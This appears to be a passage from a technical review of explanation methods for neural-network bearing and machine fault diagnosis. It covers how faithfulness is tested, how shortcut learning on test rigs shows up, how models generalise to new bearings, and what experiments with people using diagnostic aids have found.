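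Ozgunay and colleagues checked whether the diagnoses in three such cases made physical sense, but did not score the method's diagnoses on a larger set of faults. Their method also assumes that every sensor works, so it couldn't correctly diagnose the single faulty sensor in the PCA example.

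## Testing whether an explanation is correct

If a network labels a photograph "dog", anyone can see whether its heat map covers the dog, but a fault has no such outline in a vibration signal. Mey and Neufeld note that vibration data is hard to read without deep knowledge of the machine, which makes it difficult to compare explanation methods by eye. Even with photographs, visual inspection only tests whether an explanation is plausible, because the heat map can cover the dog when the network relied on the grass around it.

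Researchers test explanations indirectly. They generate signals with a known difference between classes, compare the explanation's scores with computed fault frequencies, delete the inputs that score highest, change the input slightly, or randomise the network's weights.

### Signals with a known difference

In a synthetic test, researchers decide how the classes differ, train a network to separate them, and check whether the explanation highlights that difference. Chen and colleagues tested CS-SHAP this way with simulated series of impacts. Mey and Neufeld used simpler signals to compare Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation and a global form of LIME.

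Signals in the normal class combine a sine wave of rising frequency, like the vibration of a machine speeding up, with two higher tones of constant frequency. In the other class, the sine wave is clipped at 0.7 and −0.7, which flattens its peaks and adds energy at multiples of its frequency. Both classes contain the same two tones, so a good explanation should ignore them.

Researchers trained one convolutional network on ordinary spectra and another on spectra expressed in orders, which are multiples of the rotation rate. A spectral component tied to the shaft's rotation stays at the same order when the speed changes. Both networks classified every test signal correctly.

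Ordinary LIME explains one recording at a time. To see which frequency bands matter, Global LIME replaces a band in one class with the same band from the other class across the whole dataset. The results depended strongly on how many bands the researchers used, so they averaged over several settings.

| Method | Marks what distinguishes the classes | Omits what does not | Explains individual signals |
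|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Yes, for truncated signals | Partly: ignores the tones but marks other regions in normal signals | Yes |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Yes, for truncated signals | No: marks the tones | Yes |
| Global LIME | Yes, as a broad band | Yes | No |

No method met all three conditions, although two of the verdicts are debatable. In normal signals, Grad-CAM highlighted regions where the truncated wave would have its multiples, which Mey and Neufeld call unexpected. But they accepted a similar result from global LIME because the lack of multiples identifies a normal signal. The same reasoning could apply to part of the Grad-CAM map. For relevance propagation, they plotted only the positive scores, on a logarithmic colour scale that makes weak scores look stronger, and they acknowledge that this scale may be why the tones stand out.

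We can also know how the classes differ without knowing which differences the network uses. Clipping a sine wave of amplitude 1 at 0.7 lowers its fundamental by about 19%, so a network could separate the classes using that change alone, or using any one of the harmonics that clipping adds. An explanation of such a network could be faithful even if it left out most of the differences between the classes.

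Mey and Neufeld then used real recordings of a motor, unbalanced by attached weights, as its speed gradually rose. Accuracy on the Fourier data was 99.66%, compared with a previous best of 98.2%. They kept the version of the network that did best on the test data, which may have inflated this figure slightly. For the order data, the paper reports an accuracy of 98.49% in the text but 97.6% in the table.

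An unbalanced shaft shakes the machine once per turn, so a correct explanation should highlight frequencies that change with the shaft's speed. On the Fourier data, Grad-CAM highlighted lines that shifted with speed, while relevance propagation mostly marked resonances at fixed frequencies, and its maps looked much the same for both classes. On the order data, relevance propagation clearly marked the first and second orders, and Grad-CAM became less informative. Each kind of data had its own network, so differences between the networks may explain some of the differences in the maps.

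Global LIME mostly marked orders below 10 as important, along with bands near 14, 17 and 24. It is not known whether this explanation is correct. Mey and Neufeld suggest removing everything unmarked and checking whether accuracy drops, but they did not try this.

### Scoring a model against an engineer's reasoning

For a real bearing, the computed fault frequencies can stand in for the missing answer. Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, turned this comparison into two numbers. They computed attributions φ over the envelope spectrum and let I be the set of frequencies within 2% of the outer-race fault frequency or its ten harmonics. The informative attribution share is

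IAS = Σ_{i in I} |φ_i| / Σ_i |φ_i|,

and the informative signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, is

ISNR = 10 log₁₀ ( Σ_{i in I} φ_i² / Σ_{i not in I} φ_i² ).

If the fault frequency scores 0.6 and four unrelated frequencies score 0.1 each, the fault frequency has 60% of the total score, and the ratio of its squared score to the sum of the other squared scores is 9.5 dB. Squaring reduces the effect of many small, noisy scores on the ratio.

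The researchers trained three networks on Paderborn data recorded at 1,500 rpm from healthy bearings and bearings with artificially damaged outer races. They then tested the networks on bearings whose outer races had been damaged in accelerated lifetime tests, first at 1,500 rpm and then at 900 rpm. None of these damaged bearings were in the training data, which is rare in this field. The researchers compared the networks with a simple baseline that raised an alarm when enough of the envelope's energy lay at the fault frequencies. They tuned the baseline's threshold on each dataset separately, an advantage the networks did not have.

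| Model | Precision, 1,500 rpm | Recall, 1,500 rpm | Precision, 900 rpm | Recall, 900 rpm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 98.8% | 95.6% | 99.4% | 58.1% |
| Recurrent network | 99.1% | 81.4% | 99.6% | 52.4% |
| Fully connected network | 95.8% | 63.9% | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Envelope baseline | 70.1% | 75.1% | 65.7% | 84.4% |

All three networks had precision and recall of at least 98% on the training data, so accuracy there gave no reason to prefer one, but the alignment scores did. For training faults that the baseline could detect, the convolutional network's scores showed the closest match to the engineer's reasoning, followed by the recurrent network's. Recall on the new bearings at 1,500 rpm followed the same order. Decker and colleagues used four attribution methods, so the ranking doesn't depend on a single method.

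This is the best evidence that agreement with physics can predict how a model will do on new bearings, but it is weak. With only three networks, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. At 900 rpm, even the best-aligned network missed over 40% of the faults, while the baseline missed 16%. Both measures also ignore the sign of the attributions, so a network that treated a peak at the fault frequency as evidence against a fault would score as well as one that treated it as evidence for a fault.

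*Multi-Wavelet Fusion Transformer with Token-to-Spectrum Traceback* (2026) measures how much heat maps overlap with theoretical fault bands. The maps covered 91.70% of the bands' area, and the overlap was 80.21% of the combined area of the maps and bands.

These figures are hard to interpret. The researchers drew the bands around the fault frequency and its low multiples, but the vertical axis of a time-frequency image shows carrier frequencies. For a CWRU outer-race fault, the bands would start near 107 Hz, while the resonances are around 3 kHz. The paper describes the inner-race highlights as concentrated in high-frequency resonance bands, which is hard to reconcile with so much overlap. The maps are also coarse, with 16 patches along the frequency axis. If that axis is linear up to 6 kHz, each patch spans 375 Hz, more than three times the outer-race frequency.

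### Deleting the highest-scored inputs

Fault frequencies can't show whether the network uses what the map highlights. A deletion test addresses that directly:

1. Rank the inputs by their scores.
2. Replace the top few per cent with a neutral value and record how far the model's output moves.
3. Repeat with larger shares, such as 10%, 20% and 40%.
4. Do the same with randomly chosen inputs for comparison.

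An insertion test reverses this process, starting from a neutral input and restoring the highest-scored parts first. Nguyen and colleagues ran both tests on their aircraft-engine models. Restoring the top 20% of inputs brought the prediction to within 11.7 cycles of the original with integrated gradients and 10.7 with occlusion, but only to within 39.1 with attention.

Integrated gradients and occlusion performed about equally in the deletion test on data with one operating condition, but occlusion did better on two datasets with six. Deleting the 20% of inputs ranked most important moved the prediction by 61 and 52 cycles with occlusion, compared with 42 and 35 with integrated gradients. However, the test may favour occlusion, because the test sets inputs to zero and occlusion computes its scores by setting small patches of the input to zero.

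The choice of neutral value also matters for vibration signals, because zeroing part of a raw signal leaves abrupt edges that a network could mistake for impacts. Tang and colleagues warn that unrealistic masking can distort this kind of test.

Deletion also misses absences that serve as evidence, such as the lack of fault components that identifies a healthy bearing. In the SHEP paper, Chen and colleagues found the same limitation in methods that only mask or scale a recording's own components. Inserting components from faulty recordings would be a better test of a healthy label.

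### Small changes and new training runs

An explanation that changes completely when the signal barely changes is of little use in a workshop. Bobek, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2023) point out in *Why Industry 5.0 Needs XAI 2.0?* that LIME can give an operator different explanations for very similar readings.

To test stability, researchers add a little noise to the sensor data, recompute the scores and compare the two rankings. Nguyen and colleagues added noise equal to 5% of each sensor's normal variation. The rank correlation was about 0.98 for all three methods, including attention, which had done worst in the deletion test. A stability test can identify an erratic method, but it can't show that an explanation is correct, because a method whose scores never changed would also pass.

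They also trained a second network from a different random start. The rank correlation between the two networks' explanations was only 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. Both sets of explanations may still be faithful, since two networks can learn to rely on different sensors. But if a plant retrains its model regularly, the explanation could change even when the machine has not.

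### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test of whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. Researchers compute a map, replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers, and compute the map again. They continue layer by layer towards the input. By the end, all the learned weights have been replaced, so the map should look very different from the first one.

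Some methods fail the test of randomizing a network's weights. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), randomization changed plain gradient maps of a bird a great deal, but the bird's outline stayed visible when the gradient was multiplied by the input. Guided backpropagation, a variant that passes only positive signals backwards, gave nearly the same map throughout. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that relevance propagation also kept the bird's structure after several blocks of layers were randomized.

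For example, a linear model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has the gradient (w₁, w₂), which depends only on the weights. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the scores (w₁x₁, w₂x₂), so if x₁ is much larger than x₂, the first score will usually be larger even if w₁ is smaller than w₂.

An explanation method that depends mostly on the input, and little on the network's weights, tends to highlight the tall peaks in a vibration spectrum. If one of those peaks is at the fault frequency, the method's relevance map will match bearing theory even when the weights are random. This may have happened in Mey and Neufeld's synthetic test, where relevance propagation mostly reproduced the input with altered contrast.

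*Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) adapts the layer-randomisation test to time series by averaging the similarity between the original saliency map and the maps produced after each layer is randomised. Passing is only a minimum requirement, and the result depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) found that guided backpropagation passed on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label.

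### When the tests disagree

Two sound tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three common measures. Sufficiency is how far the model's score falls when only the selected inputs remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is how far it falls when the selected inputs are removed, so higher is better. Infidelity applies random changes I to the input x and averages

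(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²,

the squared gap between the change that the attributions predict and the actual change in the score s. Lower is better here too.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests can favour different explanations. Suppose a model uses kurtosis and two envelope peaks, at 107.5 and 215 Hz, that carry the same information. Its score for an outer-race fault is 0.9 with kurtosis and at least one peak, 0.7 with one or both peaks but no kurtosis, and 0.4 with kurtosis alone. One explanation selects the 107.5 Hz peak and another selects kurtosis. The peak does better on sufficiency, because the score falls by 0.2 when only that peak is kept and by 0.5 when only kurtosis is kept. Kurtosis does better on comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the score by 0.2, while removing the 107.5 Hz peak leaves the score unchanged.

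Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of the three measures can conflict like this, and argue that the choice of measure should depend on what the explanation is for. Sufficiency would be more useful to a technician who wants one peak to verify, and comprehensiveness to a developer who needs to know what the model can't do without.

Explanation methods can also give conflicting results, as SHAP and integrated gradients did for a feed-composition fault in the study by Gravanis and colleagues. When this happens, Tang and colleagues recommend giving both methods the same target class, resolution and healthy reference, then running the same deletion, insertion and stability tests. They would accept an explanation only if it passes these tests and agrees with the fault frequencies. If neither explanation does, an expert should review the case before any maintenance starts.

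### Why agreement with fault physics is ambiguous

The last of Tang and colleagues' conditions makes sense for deciding whether to act on a diagnosis, but a faithful explanation of a bad model would fail it. Decker and colleagues give a likely example. For one real outer-race fault, the convolutional network relied mainly on the peak at the fault frequency and labelled the signal correctly, while the fully connected network relied on several unrelated peaks and missed the fault. The second network's map looks wrong to an engineer, but it may well accurately show why the network failed.

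The opposite error, a map that looks sensible even though the model is bad, is harder to notice because the engineer has no reason to look further. Tang and colleagues say that physical agreement does not by itself demonstrate fidelity or causality.

Deleting frequencies from the signal can help show whether the map or the network is at fault. If the label stays the same after the fault frequency and all its harmonics are removed, the network didn't need them, even if the map looked sensible. If removing an odd-looking band changes the label, and removing other bands of similar energy doesn't, the map was probably right and the network needs checking.

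Bobek and colleagues object to the idea that explanations should aim to match known physics. They argue that presenting knowledge engineers already have is closer to confirmation than explanation. They want explanations to extract new knowledge from models, even if it conflicts with what experts believe.

The objection is fair when the model correctly labels an obvious fault, because the highlighted frequency adds little to what an envelope spectrum already shows. It is weaker when the model is in question. Passing the check is then informative because a model can fail it, as the fully connected network in Decker and colleagues' study did.

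New knowledge is most likely to come from faults without the classic symptoms. In the 1,500 rpm test, the convolutional network detected 95.6% of the natural faults and the envelope baseline detected 75.1%, so at least a fifth of the faults were detected only by the network. Alignment scores were much lower for faults the baseline couldn't detect, and Decker and colleagues conclude that the networks use other characteristics to detect these. Those characteristics could be early signs of damage that engineers have overlooked, or peculiarities of the test rig. Engineers can't tell which from bearing theory, but they could find out by running tests on other machines.

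## What explanations have revealed about the models, and whether acting on it helps

In *Interpretation of Deep Learning Models in Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2021), Liefstingh, Taal and colleagues at the bearing maker SKF used heat maps to examine what two typical diagnostic networks had learned. They concluded that the networks mostly recognised resonances of the test rig. This is one of the clearest cases of an explanation revealing a flawed bearing model, although the heat maps were only part of the evidence.

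### Networks that recognised a test rig

The networks sorted CWRU recordings into 12 conditions: healthy bearings, ball and inner-race damage at four sizes each, and outer-race damage at three. One was a simple convolutional network with about 70,000 parameters. The other, based on a leading published design, had about 6.5 million. Each received a spectrogram of half a second of vibration. The small network reached 94.8% accuracy and the large one 96.9%.

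Grad-CAM mostly highlighted horizontal bands in the spectrograms, which are frequencies that stayed strong for the whole half second. These bands matched resonances of the rig. The researchers suspected that the networks used the average strength of each frequency and ignored how the vibration changed over time. To test this, they altered the spectrograms in two ways and reran the trained networks.

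| Change to each frequency row | Removes | Keeps | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it with its average over time | Timing of the impacts | Average strength of each frequency | Negligible |
| Scale it to the same total energy | Average strength of each frequency | Timing of the impacts | Collapse, with only a few classes partly recognised |

Both networks reacted in the same way. The largest outer-race defect was one of the classes still partly recognized after scaling, but even that result is doubtful. In informal tests, the network also gave random noise this label, with very high confidence. It has to assign one of 12 labels to any input, and a scaled spectrogram looks a lot like noise, so the correct answers may have been just its default label.

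The pattern recurred on SKF's own recordings, which came from a different bearing on a different machine. The researchers had cut grooves of six sizes, from 0.1 to 8 mm, into the outer ring and recorded each at four loads. The two networks scored 0.837 and 0.880 overall, but neither identified any of the healthy recordings correctly.

### What the heat maps showed and what the altered inputs showed

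The heat maps highlighted a band at 3 kHz, but they couldn't show whether the networks were measuring the band's strength or detecting impacts repeating within it, because the impacts excite that same band. Two tests with altered spectrograms showed that the networks needed the average strengths but not the timing. Neither test requires a heat map, so Grad-CAM's contribution was to suggest what to test.

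The results don't quite show that the networks failed to use a better clue. Each spectrogram window lasted 21 milliseconds, while impacts from the damaged CWRU outer race come every 9.3 milliseconds, so the windows had already blurred the impacts together. The fault frequency alone also couldn't have solved either task, because it is the same for every size of defect on a given race, and all the defects in SKF's own data were on the outer ring. Part of the collapse may have occurred because the networks weren't trained on scaled spectrograms. Retraining on them would have shown how useful the timing was.

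Neither test shows that the frequency strengths came from the rig rather than the damage, but Liefstingh and colleagues had other evidence for this. When they grouped the heat maps for a given CWRU defect by pattern, the groups corresponded to sensor positions, as expected if the networks had learned how vibration travels to each sensor. They also cite a 2015 study of CWRU in which the rig's assembly affected the vibration more than the defect did.

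The researchers noted, however, that a defect can itself change the transfer function, which may be why the networks did so well. If so, the networks were using a real effect of the damage, but one that looks different on every machine. The researchers concluded that the networks would fail on other machines, and even on the same machine in another configuration. This inference is reasonable, but they didn't test it on a second machine.

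### How far accuracy falls on new bearings

Each fault class in the 12-condition CWRU data comes from a single bearing, so no way of splitting the data can show whether a network recognises the fault or the bearing. To measure the difference, Vieira and colleagues trained a network once and tested it on both familiar and new bearings. They used AUROC, the chance that a recording with a given fault gets a higher score for that fault than a recording without it. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows averages over the fault types, in per cent.

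| Dataset and input | New bearings | Familiar bearings, different load, speed or severity | Later part of the training recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU, raw signal | 63.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CWRU, envelope spectrum | 63.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Paderborn, raw signal | 54.3 | 86.9 | 98.6 |
| Paderborn, envelope spectrum | 77.0 | 87.8 | 100.0 |
| Ottawa, raw signal | 87.3 | 90.2 | 99.9 |
| Ottawa, envelope spectrum | 87.3 | 93.8 | 99.9 |

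The CWRU drop probably has more than one cause. Each network learned from only three recordings, one per fault type, and the new bearings also had defects of a different size. The drop is smallest on the University of Ottawa's data, where the experimenters recorded each of 20 bearings when healthy, with a weak fault and with a strong one. The drop may be smaller there because a network can't tell healthy from faulty just by recognising the bearing.

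Vieira and colleagues also examined the 15 internal features that one of the CWRU networks weighted most heavily for each fault. Recordings of the same bearing at different loads produced nearly the same pattern in these features, but recordings of other bearings with the same race damage often did not. The features the network relied on most were therefore characteristic of particular bearings. On new bearings, its score for outer-race faults was 53.9%, barely better than guessing.

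Performance rose with the number of bearings in the training data, even when the total amount of training stayed the same. With 12 damaged CWRU bearings to learn from, a network using envelope spectra reached 74.5%, and a random forest using ordinary computed features and the heights of the envelope peaks at the fault frequencies reached 85.1%. Even the forest is far from usable, because to catch 90% of outer-race faults it would raise a false alarm on 42% of the recordings without one.

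Other studies have found smaller drops. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* cites one in which a simple statistical classifier's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 69.5% when tested on new damaged bearings, though the healthy bearings were the same as in training. The original Paderborn paper reported 98.3% on bearings absent from the training data, but Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce this result.

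Researchers who try to fix the problem often fix only part of it. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) replaced a random division of CWRU data with one that keeps all the 3-horsepower recordings for testing. No recording is then in both the training and test sets, but every test bearing is still in the training data at lower loads. Vieira and colleagues' networks scored close to 100% under this arrangement.

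Models that learn without fault labels can also take shortcuts. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used a form of layer-wise relevance propagation to examine such models. It showed that an industrial inspection detector that looked accurate in ordinary validation could systematically miss a wide range of manufacturing defects because it relied on the wrong features.

### Removing inputs

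When an explanation reveals a shortcut, the obvious remedy is to remove the inputs behind it and retrain. The retrained model has to be tested on bearings or machines that were not in the training data. On those that were, the shortcut raises accuracy, so removing it can lower the measured accuracy even when the model has improved.

Huang, Bibi and colleagues pruned the inputs of a network that diagnoses wind-turbine gearboxes (*XGBoost-Guided Spectrogram Pruning with SE-Augmented Residual CNN*, 2026). They used XGBoost, a model made of many small decision trees, to score the parts of the spectrogram by importance, then permanently removed the least important 25%. The final system recognised eight conditions at varying speeds with 97.81% accuracy, and training took about 23% less time than with the full spectrogram.

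Pruning saves useful time, but the accuracy does not show that it makes a network more reliable on other machines, because all the data came from one test rig. The system also included a new layer that reweights the network's internal maps, which may account for some of the accuracy. The importance scores came from XGBoost rather than from the network that makes the diagnosis, so the method is closer to ordinary feature selection than to acting on an explanation of the network. It would also tend to preserve shortcuts, since a rig resonance that separates the classes well would get a high score and be kept.

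To isolate the value of an explanation, researchers could train the same network on all the inputs, on those the explanation ranks as most important, and on an equal number chosen by a standard statistical ranking or at random. They would then compare the versions on machines absent from the training data. Brusa and colleagues reduced 23 features to five, but did not compare the result with a standard ranking or test it on new machines. No published study of rotating machines appears to have made the full comparison.

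### Training a network to use the right frequencies

Developers can also leave the inputs alone and change what the training rewards. One way would be to use the informative attribution share (IAS) of Decker and colleagues, the fraction of the total attribution that falls on the fault frequencies. Training would then minimise

classification error + λ(1 − IAS),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A network with 60% of its attribution on the fault frequencies would pay a penalty of 0.4λ. The penalty suits a network that only has to name the damaged part. It would get in the way of one that also has to judge the size of the damage, since the fault frequency doesn't depend on size. It would also weaken the attribution share as a check on the finished network, because a high share could mean only that the training had demanded one.

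The closest published example is *Causal explaining guided domain generalization for rotating machinery intelligent fault diagnosis* (2024). Its method trains a second model to find the features that drive the diagnosis, then steers the diagnostic network towards them. It finds these features using conditional mutual information, which measures how much information a feature adds about the label once other features are known. The paper reports that, on two datasets, steering the network this way helped it generalise to unseen conditions.

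The method targets changes in speed and load, so the result doesn't show that it works on new bearings. The word "causal" is also too strong for what the measure can show. If one bearing in the training data always has a particular resonance, that resonance carries a lot of information about the label, and the method could steer the network towards it.

In *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis*, the extra frequency target hardly changed DENet's accuracy. However, the test included no new bearings, so it couldn't have detected a benefit on them.

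An explanation can also help a developer choose between trained networks. In the study by Decker and colleagues, choosing the network with the best alignment scores over the one with the worst would have raised recall on naturally damaged bearings by about 32 points. This is the most practical gain reported so far, although it comes from only three networks. A developer with a few recordings of naturally damaged bearings could make the same choice by testing the networks on them, so the explanation is most useful when no such recordings are available.

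The comparison was also easier than it looks. The damaged bearings in the test were absent from the training set, but the healthy ones must have been in it, because it contained more healthy signals than five of the six healthy Paderborn bearings could supply at that speed. This overlap could have made false alarms rarer in the test.

### Changing the form of the input

Liefstingh and colleagues suggested preprocessing the signal to reduce machine-specific features. The envelope spectrum does this in part by leaving out the carrier frequency. Vieira and colleagues trained the same type of network on different inputs and tested each version on bearings absent from its training data, across 100 splits of the data. The figures are again AUROC, in per cent.

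| Dataset | Raw signal | Ordinary spectrum | Envelope spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU | 63.2 | 70.9 | 74.5 |
| Paderborn | 55.1 | 63.9 | 79.6 |
| Ottawa | 90.7 | 93.1 | 89.9 |

The envelope spectrum added 24 points on Paderborn and 11 on CWRU, but nothing on Ottawa. These are the largest gains on new bearings in any of the controlled comparisons here, but they did not come from an explanation. Engineers were using envelope analysis long before heat maps were used to explain neural networks. The SKF study gives a reason to expect the gain, since a network given only the envelope has less of the rig's resonance to learn.

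Diagnosing faults on a machine the model wasn't trained on is harder. *Evaluation of Input Presentation in Transfer Learning for Bearing Fault Detection* (Berenji, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 combinations of input and network on three test rigs. Each combination was trained on one rig to recognise healthy bearings, inner-race faults and outer-race faults, then tested on the others without retraining. On the original rig, every combination scored at least 96%. On a different rig, accuracy varied by up to 40 percentage points between combinations.

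Using the envelope did not reliably help. With one kind of convolutional network, it improved two of the transfers between rigs and worsened two others. The fault frequencies may partly explain why.

| Rig | Shaft speed (Hz) | Outer-race frequency (Hz) | Inner-race frequency (Hz) | Outer-race multiple of shaft speed | Inner-race multiple of shaft speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU | 29–30 | 103–107 | 156–162 | 3.58 | 5.42 |
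| MFPT | 25 | 81 | 119 | 3.24 | 4.76 |
| KAIST | 50 | 179 | 272 | 3.58 | 5.42 |

An outer-race fault on the KAIST rig produces a peak at 179 Hz, which is much closer to CWRU's inner-race frequency than to its outer-race frequency. A network that had learned from CWRU to associate a peak near 160 Hz with inner-race damage could easily mislabel the KAIST fault, even though an attribution map for the CWRU recordings would highlight the frequency an engineer would want it to use.

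Dividing every frequency by the shaft speed would remove this problem, because the CWRU and KAIST fault frequencies are almost the same multiples of shaft speed. None of the 12 combinations included this step. The rigs also had different sampling rates, so in most of the combinations the same input position represented different frequencies or times on different rigs.

Retraining on some labelled data from the new rig brought nearly all the combinations to high accuracy there. But neighbouring segments overlapped by a quarter, so the networks may again have been recognising familiar bearings. Retraining also made many of the networks less accurate on the original rig, and the size of the drop varied widely with the form of the input. A plant that uses one model for several machines would have to recheck it on all of them after each update.

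## Experiments with people diagnosing machines

An explanation can improve maintenance without changing the model, by helping people accept the model's correct diagnoses and catch its wrong ones. Only a few experiments have tested this on machine faults. Their results are mixed, and most had too few participants or too few wrong diagnoses to settle the question.

### What a valid test needs

An experiment on explanations should show participants the same model output with and without the explanation. Otherwise it also measures the value of having the model. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), people ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had a suggestion box that gave the root cause of a predicted failure, and the steps to take, before the alarm sounded. The other group worked through the procedures by hand without suggestions. If the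 first group does better, the reason could be the earlier warning, the diagnosis or the instructions. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) also simulates formaldehyde production and divides 92 people into four groups with different levels of support. One of the groups gets the AI as a complete system, so the effect of its explanations can't be assessed separately. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) avoids this problem in visual inspection by giving all the factory workers an AI aid and varying only whether it includes explanations.

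The model also has to be wrong some of the time. Suppose it diagnoses 100 machines and gets 80 right. Without explanations, people accept 70 of the 80 correct diagnoses and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 78 of the correct diagnoses and 16 of the wrong ones. If people who reject a wrong diagnosis always find the right one, explanations raise the number of correct decisions from 80 to 82, but people catch only 4 of the model's 20 errors instead of 10. Judged by overall accuracy alone, this is an improvement, yet a plant where missed faults are expensive could be much worse off. Researchers therefore need to report decisions about correct and wrong diagnoses separately.

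It is harder to decide how often the aid should be wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people solved mazes with a simulated AI. The researchers set its accuracy at 80% because people working alone had scored 83.5% in pilot studies. If an aid is far more accurate than its users, they may do best to accept all its answers, which leaves little for an explanation to improve.

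Good diagnostic models rarely make mistakes, so realistic experiments have to be very large. Suppose people catch 50% of wrong diagnoses without an explanation and 65% with one. Researchers would need about 170 wrong diagnoses per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, assuming independent judgements. If the model is wrong 3% of the time, that means more than 5,000 diagnoses per condition. Experimenters usually use a less accurate model instead, which is reasonable, but people may be more alert to errors when they see them often.

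Trust is worth measuring, but not as a substitute for measuring whether people make correct decisions. *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe G., 2021) cites an earlier experiment in which people did worst when they received any information about a model's reasoning, although they reported understanding the system better when they received more. The engineers' confidence ratings in the tool-wear study likewise don't show whether their decisions were correct.

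In the maze study, the researchers wrote the explanations and made sure they were accurate whenever the AI's answer was correct. This design isolates how people respond to good explanations. A real attribution method can highlight the wrong sensor even when the fault label is right, so results with explanations written by hand are closer to a best case.

### Feature weights and rules for a hydraulic system

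Rajabiyazdi and colleagues ran the best-documented experiment on machine diagnosis. They asked 24 chemical engineering students at the University of Toronto to judge the condition of a valve, a pump and a cooler in a hydraulic system. Ten had worked in process operations, for about two years on average, and eleven had moderate knowledge of machine learning.

In each of 48 trials, a decision aid labelled one component as normal, slightly faulty or failed, and the student then gave their own answer. Every student completed 12 trials with each of four displays, in an order that varied between students:

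- no explanation;
- feature weights, a graph of how much each of five sensor readings contributed to the aid's answer;
- decision rules, IF–THEN conditions for the readings with a weight of at least 0.2;
- feature weights and decision rules together.

The aid was wrong in eight trials, two with each display. In four of them, it used a reading that the imaginary company's procedure did not include. In the other four, it gave too much weight to a reading that the procedure treated as unreliable. Some of the system's "sensors" are values computed from several others, and the procedure gave these the lowest weight when they were within 0.5% of their thresholds.

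This should have favoured the explanations, because students who looked at the feature weights could see a forbidden reading or a misplaced weight directly, while those without them had to work out the answer and notice that it differed from the aid's.

The table gives the odds ratio for each explanation compared with no explanation, followed by its p-value. An odds ratio above 1 means students did better with the explanation.

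| Outcome | Feature weights | Decision rules | Both | p-value across all four displays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 1.52 (0.06) | 0.96 (0.88) | 1.23 (0.33) | 0.15 |
| Accepting the aid when it was right | 1.61 (0.07) | 0.88 (0.60) | 1.19 (0.48) | 0.12 |
| Rejecting the aid when it was wrong | 1.43 (0.42) | 1.30 (0.55) | 1.43 (0.42) | 0.83 |

The paper prints 0.17 where the table has 1.19, but 0.17 is the regression coefficient, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.19.

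None of the differences is statistically significant, and neither are those in trust, workload and response time. The paper also reports no significant difference in the students' confidence in their answers, with a p-value of 0.66, but the test statistic printed next to it (F = 2.56 with 3 and 69 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06. The explanations may therefore have affected confidence more than the reported p-value suggests, though the paper doesn't report whether confidence rose or fell.

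Rajabiyazdi and colleagues reasonably conclude that disclosing a model's reasons doesn't necessarily improve performance, but their experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. With two errors per display and 24 students, each condition gave only 48 chances to reject a wrong answer. Based on the published standard error, the odds ratio for the effect of feature weights on rejection has a 95% confidence interval of 0.60 to 3.36. If students rejected half of the wrong answers without an explanation, the rate with feature weights could be anywhere from 37% to 77%.

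The result for correct diagnosis is more precise because it draws on all 12 trials with each display. An odds ratio of 1.52 would raise correct diagnoses from 80% to about 86%, a useful improvement. But this was one of nine such comparisons in the study, so one p-value as low as 0.06 would not be surprising even if none of the explanations had any effect.

Two design choices also made a benefit harder to find. The researchers had trained the students to solve each trial themselves by reading five values off the graphs, comparing them with thresholds, averaging the resulting probabilities and choosing the state with the highest average. They also kept a table of the thresholds and probabilities on the screen, whichever display the students had. The whole study took four and a half hours on average, so students had time to follow this procedure, and those who did needed neither the aid nor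 its explanation. A technician facing an unfamiliar alarm usually has no such procedure to follow.

The researchers also chose to simplify the model. The original was a random forest with thousands of trees and 68 features, including the kurtosis and skewness of sensor signals. For the experiment, they kept five average readings per component and calculated the weights with their own formula. They suggest that students might have benefited more from the explanations without these restrictions. The extra features might instead have made the explanations less helpful, since an average reading is much easier to relate to a pump than the skewness of a signal.

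### Explanations that compare or give context

The same group at Toronto later had more success with other kinds of explanation. *Human performance consequences of normative and contrastive explanations* (Gentile, Donmez and Jamieson, 2023) again tested a machine-learning aid for maintaining a hydraulic system. A normative explanation generally shows what is typical of a condition, which might be the usual temperature range of a healthy cooler. A contrastive explanation generally shows why the model chose one condition over another, and might list the readings that favour "failed" over "slightly faulty" for the cooler.

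The experiment had 24 participants. According to Gentile's summary in *Publications*, normative explanations lowered decision time and workload, and adding contrastive explanations also made people better at telling the aid's correct answers from its wrong ones. The second result is more important, because people can also decide quickly by accepting every answer without checking, and faster decisions are only an advantage if they are no less accurate.

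A follow-up with another 24 participants added counterfactual explanations, which reduced false alarms. They may also have lowered decision time and workload, but Gentile advises caution about those benefits and calls the overall improvement in reliance minor.

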